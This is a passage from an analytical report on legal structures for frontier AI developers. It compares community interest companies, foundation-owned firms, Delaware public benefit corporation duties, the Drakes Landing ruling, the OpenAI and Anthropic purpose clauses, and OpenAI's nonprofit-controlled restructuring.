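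The regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* (2025) explains that under the asset lock, a community interest company (CIC) may only sell its assets at full market value, pass them to a charity or another asset-locked body that its articles name or the regulator approves, or transfer them in some other way that benefits the community. A CIC can give up its status only by dissolving or becoming a charity. It can never become an ordinary company, so an exit like xAI's would be impossible.

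Under the dividend cap, a CIC's total dividends to private shareholders cannot exceed 35% of its profits. Suppose a developer needs £10 billion to train a model that would then earn £4 billion a year in distributable profit, and investors want a 10% annual return. They would value an ordinary company with those profits at £40 billion, so its founders could raise the £10 billion by selling a quarter of the shares. A CIC could pay out only £1.4 billion a year. If it spent the other £2.6 billion on the community, its shares would be worth £14 billion, and the founders would have to sell 71% of them to raise the same sum. If the model cost £15 billion, the ordinary company would have to sell 37.5% of its shares, but the CIC could not raise the full amount by selling shares.

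The CIC could instead reinvest its £2.6 billion, which might increase later dividends, but investors would still receive at most 35% of any extra profit. They can't get round the cap by selling their shares back to the company at a gain, because the company may not pay more than the shares' paid-up value, which is the amount it originally received for them. The Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Information Pack* (2026) gives the example of a £1 share issued at a premium of £2.50, for a paid-up value of £3.50. The paid-up value stays at £3.50 even if someone later buys the share from another investor for £5. If the company winds up, shareholders get back no more than the capital originally invested and any unpaid dividend.

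The rules used to be tighter. Until October 2014 there was also a cap on each share's dividend, at 20% of its paid-up value. The regulator's notice, *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014), gave as one reason for removing it that it discouraged investors. (The *Information Pack* still prints the old cap, so founders should rely on the newer guidance.)

These limits fit badly with frontier training budgets because investors' money is at risk for years before there are any profits to share. Investors accept that risk for the chance of a very large gain, and the cap removes most of that gain without reducing what they could lose. A 10% annual dividend on $100 billion of share capital would be $10 billion. An ordinary company could pay that from $10 billion of distributable profit, but a CIC would need about $28.6 billion.

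Borrowing is only a partial solution. A CIC may borrow at commercial rates and use its assets as security, which might pay for data centres. Lenders have less reason to finance a training run that may leave them with nothing to seize. The law also caps interest that depends on the company's performance, at 20% a year of the average amount outstanding. Recruitment would also be harder, because a CIC's shares would be a weak substitute for the shares rival developers give their staff.

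OpenAI tried a looser limit with its earlier "capped-profit" company, which stopped paying investors once they had earned a set multiple of their money. OpenAI raised billions of dollars that way, so investors will accept some limit if it is high enough. But the 2025–2026 edition of the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* notes that the cap risked putting off investors who wanted a larger gain, and OpenAI removed it in the 2025 restructuring. Of the seven AI developers the Future of Life Institute compared in July 2025, only OpenAI had such a cap.

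An asset lock is also limited because it controls where a company's wealth ends up but has little effect on how the company earns it. In the release decision from the previous section, going ahead was worth $1.5 billion to the company. If shareholders received only 35% of that, they would still gain about $0.5 billion and so would still favour the release.

The community interest test offers a little more protection, because the regulator can count harm to the public against a CIC. But the regulator's office is small. It spent £380,212 in 2024–25, according to the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025), which a developer with a budget of £10 billion a year would spend in about 20 minutes. CICs must also avoid deep involvement in politics, which is awkward for a developer that wants to argue for AI laws.

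### Separating votes from money

A foundation-owned company raises capital by selling investors shares that carry rights to most of the profits but few of the votes. The best-known example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no owners itself, holds about 28% of the company's shares but about 77% of the votes through a holding company.

Novo Nordisk does this with two classes of share. Out of every 100 shares, about 24 are A shares, which the foundation keeps and which carry ten times as many votes as B shares. The other 76 are B shares, which trade on the stock market, and the foundation holds about four of them. The foundation therefore has about 77% of the votes with about 28% of the shares (244 of 316 votes, counting one vote per B share).

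This leaves plenty of room to raise money. For every 100 existing shares, the company could sell another 171 B shares to outsiders before the foundation lost its voting majority, and by then the foundation would own only about 10% of the company. OpenAI's structure protects its nonprofit's control even more. The Grunin Center reports that the nonprofit appoints the entire board as long as it holds its Class N stock and the stock's terms stay the same. Selling new shares dilutes the nonprofit's claim on profits but doesn't affect its power to appoint the board. At the restructuring, Microsoft had a 27% stake and the nonprofit had 26%, but Microsoft had no right to appoint directors.

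Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, recommended something similar while OpenAI was still negotiating its structure. She proposed giving a chosen group of stewards "mission shares", which would carry extra votes and could not be sold. She considers PBC status a real step away from maximising profit, but incomplete because the mission also needs people with the power to defend it. That seems right, although those people also need a reason to defend it.

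A foundation that controls a company does not necessarily run it for the public's benefit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes include providing a stable basis for the company's business as well as supporting science and humanitarian causes. In late 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how much of the board to replace. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company. The foundation had real power over the board, but it used that power to improve a struggling business. A founder who wants a foundation to put safety first has to write that into the foundation's purposes and choose its board accordingly.

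US tax law makes the Danish model harder for American founders to copy. It generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a business's voting stock. An exception covers a foundation that owns all of the voting stock and gives all the profits to charity, but a company with outside investors who expect a return can't use it. The 20% limit doesn't apply to public charities or to trusts that aren't charities. Founders should settle the tax question before they adopt the model.

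A cooperative also separates votes from money by giving each member one vote, however much they have invested. It distributes its surplus according to how much members buy from it or work for it. An investor with $1 billion has little reason to accept one vote and a modest return, so most of the capital has to come from members and lenders. A developer run as a workers' cooperative with 5,000 employees would need $2 million from each of them to raise $10 billion from its members. Some cooperatives sell non-voting shares to outsiders, but they usually raise far less this way than a frontier developer needs. Members' interests may also differ from the public's, since members would share in the profits of a risky release.

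### How common these forms are

According to the Grunin Center's latest edition, 42 states and the District of Columbia have benefit corporation laws. One of its graphics still shows the earlier figure of 41, but 42 matches its list of eight states without such a law. The increase doesn't reflect a new law, because the only social enterprise bill to pass in 2025 was Indiana's, which created a category for businesses that employ people who have trouble finding work.

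The same edition makes a first attempt to count benefit corporations. Its researchers could verify public records in 13 jurisdictions, and the figures add up to 6,824 companies. Colorado has 3,057 and New York 2,170, together more than three-quarters of the total. Only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026, and if the rest are inactive, the total falls to roughly 4,800.

However, the count of 6,824 leaves out Delaware, whose registry doesn't publish a list, so it misses OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the other benefit corporations that a large investor would recognise. For some other states, including Nevada, Texas and Maryland, the researchers found examples but no complete list. The count also excludes more than 3,000 benefit LLCs, a related form for limited liability companies, that they found in Oregon. Nor does it measure size, so a bakery in Denver would count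 as much as a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Britain keeps better records than the United States. It had 37,081 community interest companies (CICs) in March 2025, more than five times the number of US benefit corporations that the Grunin Center could verify. The regulator's annual report includes case studies of a repair workshop and a network of outdoor swimming groups. The form is clearly popular with small local ventures, but that is little evidence of whether it could support a company with the budget needed to train frontier AI models.

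### Which need points to which form

The amount of money required rules out more forms than anything else, so founders should begin there.

- If gifts, grants and loans will cover the budget, a charity gives the strongest protection. In Britain a CIC may be better if the founders want to be paid and also sit on the board, which is difficult in a charity.
- If the company must sell billions of dollars' worth of shares, and the founders trust whoever will hold the votes, a Delaware PBC is enough. It protects directors who want to spend money on safety.
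- If the founders do not trust future shareholders, or their own future selves, they should give the power to appoint directors to a charity, foundation or trust. The company underneath can still be a PBC.
- If there is one thing the company must never do, the founders should prohibit it in the charter, whichever form they choose.
- If the main aim is for the public to share in the profits, a large stake for a charity will do this at less cost to fundraising than a cap on everyone's dividends.
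- If the people who need protection are a definite group who can also supply the capital, a cooperative makes sense. This is unlikely for a frontier developer.

A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars and worries about investor pressure will usually end up with a PBC controlled by a body with no private owners. It should set up that body before the first large share sale, because investors who already have votes will want something in return for giving them up.

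## Writing the purpose and the directors' duties

A purpose clause is worth drafting only if it changes what directors may or must do. Directors of an ordinary company already have broad freedom, so a founder needs to know its limits before trying to extend it.

### What an ordinary board may do

A Delaware court set one limit on directors in *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified-advertising website craigslist. Craig Newmark, its founder, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, held most of the shares and ran the site much like a community service, with most listings free. eBay owned 28.4% of craigslist and had started a competing site. To keep eBay from taking control, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a device that dilutes an unwelcome buyer's stake, and defended it in court as a way to preserve craigslist's culture after their deaths. The court struck down the pill, holding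 that directors who choose a for-profit company with outside shareholders must promote its value for those shareholders and can't use the company's powers for an admittedly different purpose.

The craigslist judgment limits the reasons directors can give more than it limits their conduct. Craigslist had given most of its service away for years, and the court did not order it to start charging for listings. To overcome the business judgment rule, a shareholder has to show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. The board of an AI developer can therefore delay a model and cite lawsuits, lost customers or the threat of regulation, and no judge will check its calculations. The board gets into legal trouble if it announces that the delay will cost shareholders money they will never recover and that it is putting humanity's interests ahead of theirs. The law firm Cooley says directors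 of an ordinary company may weigh other people's interests only insofar as this advances the shareholders' financial interests.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Meta case, rules out one way around this, because it limits directors' duties to their shareholders' stake in that one company. The $10 trillion catastrophe in the release example would badly damage the other investments that most shareholders hold, often through pension funds, but Meta's board may disregard its own shareholders' losses on those investments.

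### The three interests and the safe harbour

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law replaces this single aim with a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute doesn't rank these interests or set a minimum weight for any of them. A board could probably put the shareholders first in every close case and still comply, provided it honestly weighed the other two. The founders choose the public benefit, but the duty to people affected by the company applies whatever they write, and for a developer of advanced AI those people might include nearly everyone. The wording of the purpose clause, good or bad, therefore matters less than one might expect.

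Section 365(b) then protects directors who have made a balancing decision. It treats them as having met their fiduciary duties if the decision satisfies three conditions:

- They were informed. A board that voted on a release without reading its own staff's safety report would risk failing here.
- They were disinterested. A director with a side deal that depends on the release would fail, but owning shares in the company isn't normally enough. A founder with $10 billion of stock can vote on a release that would raise its price.
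- The decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If one sensible person could have approved it, it passes.

Directors who never consider the public breach their balancing duty, but they would normally owe no damages. Most Delaware charters protect directors from damages for carelessness, though they can't do so for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't by itself count as either if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) advises PBCs to check whether their charters change this default. A founder who wants directors to risk damages for ignoring the duty should consider changing it, but should expect good directors to be harder to recruit.

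### Drakes Landing and the sale of control

For 13 years nobody knew how a court would apply these provisions when a PBC changed hands. The first written ruling came on 29 July 2026. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, dismissed a suit by shareholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. (Nathan Cook is a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery.)

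MPower had promised its lenders that it would hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and it was going to fall short. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its shares. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million of new financing on condition that they could convert their debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, against $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85%. They would also choose seven directors and could veto mergers, new shares and changes of management.

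The board handed the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and gave other possible investors about nine days to make an offer. Holders of more than half the shares objected in writing and asked for a vote. The chief executive and one of the company's lawyers had also recommended a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one.

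In an ordinary company, a deal like this triggers the Revlon duty, named after a 1986 case involving the cosmetics maker. Directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders, and courts later review whether they did so reasonably instead of deferring to them. Cook treated the duty and the review separately. He held that the duty to seek the best price can't apply to a PBC, because directors can't maximise price and balance three interests at once. He thought some version of the review, which he called enhanced scrutiny, might survive, since selling control tempts directors to favour themselves whatever the charter contains.

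The shareholders lost because of what they left out of their complaint. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They attacked only the search for a better price, which concerns one of the three interests. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, notes that the complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The shareholders later argued that no balancing had taken place, but Cook ruled that they had raised this too late and without supporting facts. He also pointed out that they had never asked for the company's records. He held that a decision fails the third condition only if the company gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

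So the ruling does not show that the committee balanced anything. MPower's students, the people its public benefit was meant to serve, played almost no part in the case. The balancing duty served as a defence for directors who had given control to two lenders despite the objections of most shareholders. It also protected the lenders, because they could not be liable for helping the directors breach a duty when the law treated the directors as having met it.

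PBC status may not have been decisive either. In 2025 Delaware added a safe harbour, available to every corporation, for deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith. Cook would "almost certainly" have dismissed the case under that rule as well. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes section 365(b) as a business judgment rule in statutory form. In other words, PBC directors get roughly the deference that other directors have long had, but for decisions made for a wider range of reasons.

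Cook wrote in the opinion that shareholders who call a PBC's directors uninformed must allege facts about all three interests. Morrison Foerster points out that, on one reading, directors could defend themselves by showing that they had informed themselves about any one of the three. An AI developer's board could then study the revenue forecast, ignore the safety report and still count as informed. That would defeat the purpose of the statute. Cook probably meant only that allegations about price alone are not enough. He did not need to settle the point, because this complaint concerned only price.

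He also left open whether "PBC enhanced scrutiny" exists. If it does, judges would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonable choices, a stricter test than asking whether any sensible person could approve the result. But the safe harbour might still end a case before that test mattered. Nobody yet knows whether judges should use the stricter or the looser standard to decide if directors were "informed".

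A higher court could change much of this. The losing side in Delaware normally has 30 days to appeal. Neither Greco and Guarnera's article of 27 August nor Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (September 2026) mentions an appeal, but one may have been filed.

The sale of Twitter shows the difference the ruling could make. In April 2022 Twitter, then a Delaware shareholder company, agreed to sell itself to Elon Musk for $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion. Its directors didn't have to sell, but once they had decided to, they had to choose a buyer by price, even though many of Twitter's staff and users feared what Musk would do with it. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote that a board in this position can't consider which bidder would be the best steward for employees, customers or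 society. When Musk tried to back out that July, the board sued to hold him to the deal, and he completed it in October.

If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have chosen a lower offer from a buyer with better plans, had there been one. Some lawyers therefore call PBC status a "sweet pill", meaning a milder takeover defense than the poison pill. If an AI developer that is a PBC were offered $500 billion by a buyer who would close its safety team and $450 billion by a buyer who would keep it, its directors could lawfully accept the lower offer. They could also accept the higher one, as long as they were informed and disinterested.

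### The two purpose clauses

In their charters, both quoted by CNA, OpenAI and Anthropic name humanity as the beneficiary but promise different things. OpenAI's mission, under its October 2025 charter, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. Anthropic's May 2026 charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

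| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company undertakes | To "ensure" a result | To "develop and maintain" a technology |
| How | Including by research it conducts or funds | "responsibly" |
| Which technology | "artificial general intelligence" | "advanced AI" |
| For whom | "all of humanity" | "humanity" |
| Over what period | Not stated | "long term" |
| Interests that count on safety and security | The mission only | All three, balanced |

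"Ensure" is the more ambitious verb, since no company can ensure how a technology that others are also building will affect everyone. It also gives OpenAI's board more options, because the company could in principle stop training models, fund other people's research and still be pursuing its mission. Anthropic's clause is written for a company that builds AI. "Responsibly" would surely cover a pause, but a board that gave up development permanently would find it harder to argue that it was still promoting the benefit in its charter.

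Anthropic's clause describes the technology better. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 policy document separate from the company's legal charter, defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model could fall far short of that standard and still help somebody attack a power grid. A director might argue that OpenAI's mission has little to do with such a model, whereas the phrase "advanced AI" in Anthropic's clause plainly covers it. OpenAI's directors would still have to consider the people an attack might harm, except where they may consider only the mission.

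"All of humanity" sounds broader than "humanity", and might help someone who objects to a product that enriches one country and harms another. But neither clause includes a rule for weighing some people's gains against others' losses. Anthropic's "long term" gives its directors a reason to accept delay, but a director who wants to move faster could also cite it, arguing that future generations will benefit from faster progress.

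Anthropic and OpenAI have both reworded their stated purposes. In its first charter, from 2021, Anthropic promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The present version refers to benefit instead of improvement, which is arguably better for safety, because avoiding a disaster benefits humanity but hardly improves it. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, and Fortune (2026) reports that the last change removed every reference to safety.

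Yet OpenAI's charter is the stricter of the two about safety decisions. Before the restructuring went ahead, the California Attorney General (2025) required a charter provision under which directors deciding "safety and security issues" may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment, and Delaware News (2025) reports that the company must also use the principles of the OpenAI Charter in carrying out its mission. One of these principles is much more specific than anything in either purpose clause. It is a promise to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and start helping it.

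Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, had feared that directors would only have to balance the mission against investors' returns. It now calls the mission-only rule the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states won (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The rule's legal basis is untested in court. Delaware lets a charter limit a board's authority, but section 365(a) requires PBC directors to balance three interests, and a shareholder could argue that a charter can't remove a statutory duty. Even if a court sided with OpenAI, it would be unclear whether the safe harbour protects directors who follow the rule, because it covers decisions that involve balancing and theirs would not.

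### One release under both charters

In the earlier example, releasing a model was worth $1.5 billion to the developer on average and cost outsiders $9.5 billion, because of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Suppose staff showed the board those figures.

Anthropic's directors would weigh the shareholders' $1.5 billion against the harm to outsiders and the company's public benefit. They could refuse to release the model, and shareholders would have almost no chance of overturning the decision. Anthropic warned investors, in the documents it filed before going public, that the board might not resolve such conflicts in their favour. But the directors could also approve the release, perhaps arguing that the model will speed up medical research or that a less careful rival will take the market if they hold back. A court could uphold that decision without agreeing with it, because it would ask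 only whether the directors were informed and disinterested and whether any sensible person could have made the same choice.

OpenAI's directors could not count the shareholders' gain, so they would have to refuse the release if it would do nothing except make money for investors. They could still use the medical argument and the one about rivals, because both concern humanity. They could also argue that profits pay for research, which the charter names as a means to the mission. For that argument to succeed on these figures, the $1.5 billion would have to do more than $9.5 billion of good, over six times its value. A director who is confident enough about OpenAI's research might believe this.

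OpenAI's directors may pursue profit in a safety decision if they can present it as a means to the mission, much as directors of an ordinary company may protect the public if they can present that as a means to profit. The mission-only rule still helps, because directors have to argue from the mission and can't justify a safety decision simply by saying it is more profitable. The rule matters only when the mission and commercial success conflict, though OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the PBC form as ensuring that they "advance together".

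The rule's effect depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain points out that the definition includes everything the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board decides. A release that carries a risk of catastrophe should qualify on any reading, but a budget may not. In the same example, $600 million of extra testing reduced the danger tenfold but saved the company only $450 million. If the directors treat the testing as a safety issue, the cost to shareholders is irrelevant and they should approve it. If they see it as one line in a spending plan, they may weigh it against returns and cut it. A founder who copies this rule should list the decisions it covers, including release dates and testing budgets, and should let someone other than the chief executive settle doubtful cases.

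### Whether anyone could breach such a clause

"The benefit of humanity" excludes almost nothing. Any product that people want to buy benefits somebody, and its developer can describe most dangers as a necessary part of progress. A shareholder who sued would have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could see releasing the product as beneficial. That seems close to impossible, so on this view the purpose clause has little practical force.

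Cooley, a law firm that advises PBCs, warns that a vague, aspirational purpose makes it harder for directors to show whose interests they considered and why, and it recommends defining the benefit precisely. But after *Drakes Landing*, shareholders must allege that directors failed to inform themselves or to balance the competing interests, so a vague clause probably helps careless boards avoid liability more often than it puts careful boards at risk.

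One reasonable objection to a precise purpose is that it goes out of date. Anthropic wrote its first clause in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and a list of specific dangers from that year would have missed some that its board now has to consider. A broad purpose lets directors turn down money for a reason that nobody foresaw. Whoever appoints the directors can also use it as a standard for replacing them, without having to prove a breach in court. But while a broad purpose helps directors who want to be careful, it gives the public little protection from those who don't.

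Founders can keep a broad purpose and also add a few narrow rules to the charter, such as one forbidding the release of any model above a stated capability until outside testers have reported to the board in writing. Directors have discretion about how to balance interests, but they may not break the charter, so a judge would only have to find out whether the report existed. But this rule might delay an urgent security fix, so it needs an emergency exception that requires written reasons. A developer could also comply by hiring undemanding testers, so the rule should specify who chooses them.

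Legislators could require something similar of every developer. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and found their unusual structures full of conflicts. They propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. This requirement would have a large advantage over any charter provision because a company couldn't drop it as quietly as xAI dropped its PBC status. With such a committee, directors would also find it difficult to claim that nobody had told them about a danger, and the committee's minutes would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

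Delaware law already provides part of this. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, the state's supreme court allowed a suit against directors who had no system for monitoring food safety. The board of an AI developer with no system for monitoring catastrophic risk would risk a similar suit today. A compulsory committee would make the duty clearer and let shareholders sue before a disaster happens.

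The proposal would not specify how the committee's members should use the information. In a shareholder company, they would still owe their loyalty to shareholders and would have the same reason as the rest of the board to approve the $1.5 billion release. A law limited to startups would also not cover Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, which belong to two of the largest companies in the world. The proposal would do more good if it covered every frontier developer and included a rule like OpenAI's, requiring the committee to decide safety questions without considering shareholders' financial interests.

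## Putting a nonprofit in charge of the board: OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of OpenAI's business. This arrangement came out of ten years of decisions, and nobody planned it in its present form. At one point, OpenAI's leaders tried to end the charity's control.

### A charity, then a company under it

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, according to papers OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator. They chose a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders, so nobody could buy OpenAI or vote out its board. The main outside check was the state of Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve. In OpenAI's case, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

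In 2019 the charity created a for-profit company to raise money from investors. The company began as a limited partnership and later became a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners can set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's operating agreement put the mission above everything else. The charity's board also managed the company, so its directors could stop a product themselves. Investors had a claim on profits, up to a cap, but no vote on who sat on the charity's board.

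### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, and the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors didn't need the consent of Microsoft or any other investor, and nobody seriously disputed their legal power to dismiss him.

The directors had much less leverage than legal power. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Investors had no vote over the board, though Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned after four days and most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors could have refused to give in and kept control of OpenAI, but it might have had hardly any staff left.

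The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm found that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published, they had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

The review found that the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product, so it is doubtful that the episode proves, as many people claim, that commercial pressure will defeat a board that puts safety first. Still, a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it will also struggle to judge safety. Dismissing a popular chief executive with little explanation is also one of the most provocative things a board can do, and employees are much less likely to resign over a two-month delay in releasing a model.

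A board that may have to dismiss its chief executive should have a successor ready and reasons it can give the staff the same day. It should also expect employees to consider their own financial interests. Current and former OpenAI employees own ordinary shares, which gives them a reason to side with investors when caution costs money.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI's leaders wanted a different structure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October after news of the plan came out, and OpenAI announced the details in December. A new PBC would have run the business, and the charity would have hired staff for projects in health care, education and science. The charity would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

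In April 2025 more than 30 people, including legal scholars, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, asked Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. OpenAI gave way at least in part in May, saying that the charity would keep control and that the LLC would become a PBC beneath it. OpenAI presented this as no change, since it "is today a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit" and would remain one.

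The objectors replied that "control" had changed its meaning. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), who had both signed a letter against the plan, pointed out that a PBC's directors may choose profit over purpose even when a nonprofit has appointed them. The change also threatened the attorneys general's power. They could sue the charity over how it managed the business, but if it only appointed directors, they might win an order that it could no longer carry out.

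OpenAI did not concede the legal case. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) maintained that many of the arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But it needed both attorneys general to let the transaction through, and it negotiated with them until October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the December plan:

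| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The charity | A separate PBC board | A PBC board that the charity appoints |
| Rank of the mission | Above profit | At best, balanced against profit | Above profit on safety and security, otherwise balanced |
| Charity's power over releases | Full | None | Can halt them through a committee |
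| Who governs artificial general intelligence | The charity | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the charity's safety powers |
| Charity's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Dorff and Whitmer wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general obtained that priority only for safety and security, so it might not cover a decision to lobby against an AI law. Dorff and Whitmer also asked for the certificate to explain what safety and benefit to humanity meant, but it does not. OpenAI Group must publish the 2018 OpenAI Charter, but Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's promise to help a careful rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation,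 and it is not.

Even so, the attorneys general kept the charity from becoming a rich grant-maker with no say over OpenAI's models. They had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity. A founder who starts with an ordinary PBC will have no state official protecting the mission when investors later ask for changes.

### What the Foundation can do

On 28 October 2025 the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the LLC became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a 26% stake and a warrant that lets it acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

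The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new investment at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If investors spent all of it on new shares and the Foundation bought none, its 26% stake would fall to about 22%.

The Foundation's control is unaffected, because its Class N stock carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove any director at any time. Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. *Not For Private Gain* warns that shareholders could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously.

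That would be difficult in practice. At the recapitalisation, the other shareholders held 74% of the stock, so the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have had to vote for removal. Microsoft, with 27%, could have blocked it alone. Even if investors succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

A more serious gap is that the Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock, and its control with it, whenever it chooses, as the agreement with the California Attorney General expressly states. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The Attorney General could then hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but would probably have to go to court to stop the change.

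The two states' conditions overlap heavily. Apart from the rules on safety decisions, these matter most to a designer:

- OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, or (with some exceptions) issue new shares that can vote for directors.
- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation whatever staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
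- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the company's own board judges which relationships compromise a director.
- OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't drop it on its own the way xAI dropped its PBC status.

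### Nine directors on both boards

Most of these powers would matter only if the Foundation's directors disagreed with the company's, but the two boards are largely made up of the same people. Including the appointments OpenAI had announced by September 2026, the Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's entire board, nine of its 11 directors would be voting on whether to replace themselves.

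OpenAI says that it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because people who sit on the company's board know far more about the business than outsiders who meet a few times a year. But a Foundation director can get that information without a vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board as an observer and receives the same papers as its members.

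The shared directors owe different duties in each role. As Foundation directors they serve the mission, while as company directors they must balance it against shareholders' returns, except on safety and security. The attorneys general require them to take annual training on the difference, but this seems unlikely to change much. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that follows OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

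Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a large enough customer to be featured on OpenAI's website.

If the shared directors mainly think like company directors, the Class N stock protects them from Microsoft and the other large investors without making them answer to anyone else. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving its charity special voting rights, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk. Such voting rights can protect the mission from investors, but they can also protect the current directors from everyone, and outsiders may not be able to tell which is happening until the mission and the directors' own interests conflict.

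Two directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only the Foundation. Christiano joined in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer at the company. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

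The attorneys general had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025, but appointing a specialist seems better for safety than moving an existing director. Christiano and Kolter can't outvote the other nine, so their influence will depend mostly on the smaller Safety and Security Committee, where both sit.

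Even a fully separate Foundation would have money at stake. In the earlier release example, a 26% stake would give the Foundation $390 million of the developer's $1.5 billion gain. Each dollar of its grants would have to do about $24 of good to make up for the $9.5 billion of harm to outsiders, so directors who looked at the figures honestly would refuse the release. But because the money would go to a good cause, they may find it easier to convince themselves that a risky release is justified.

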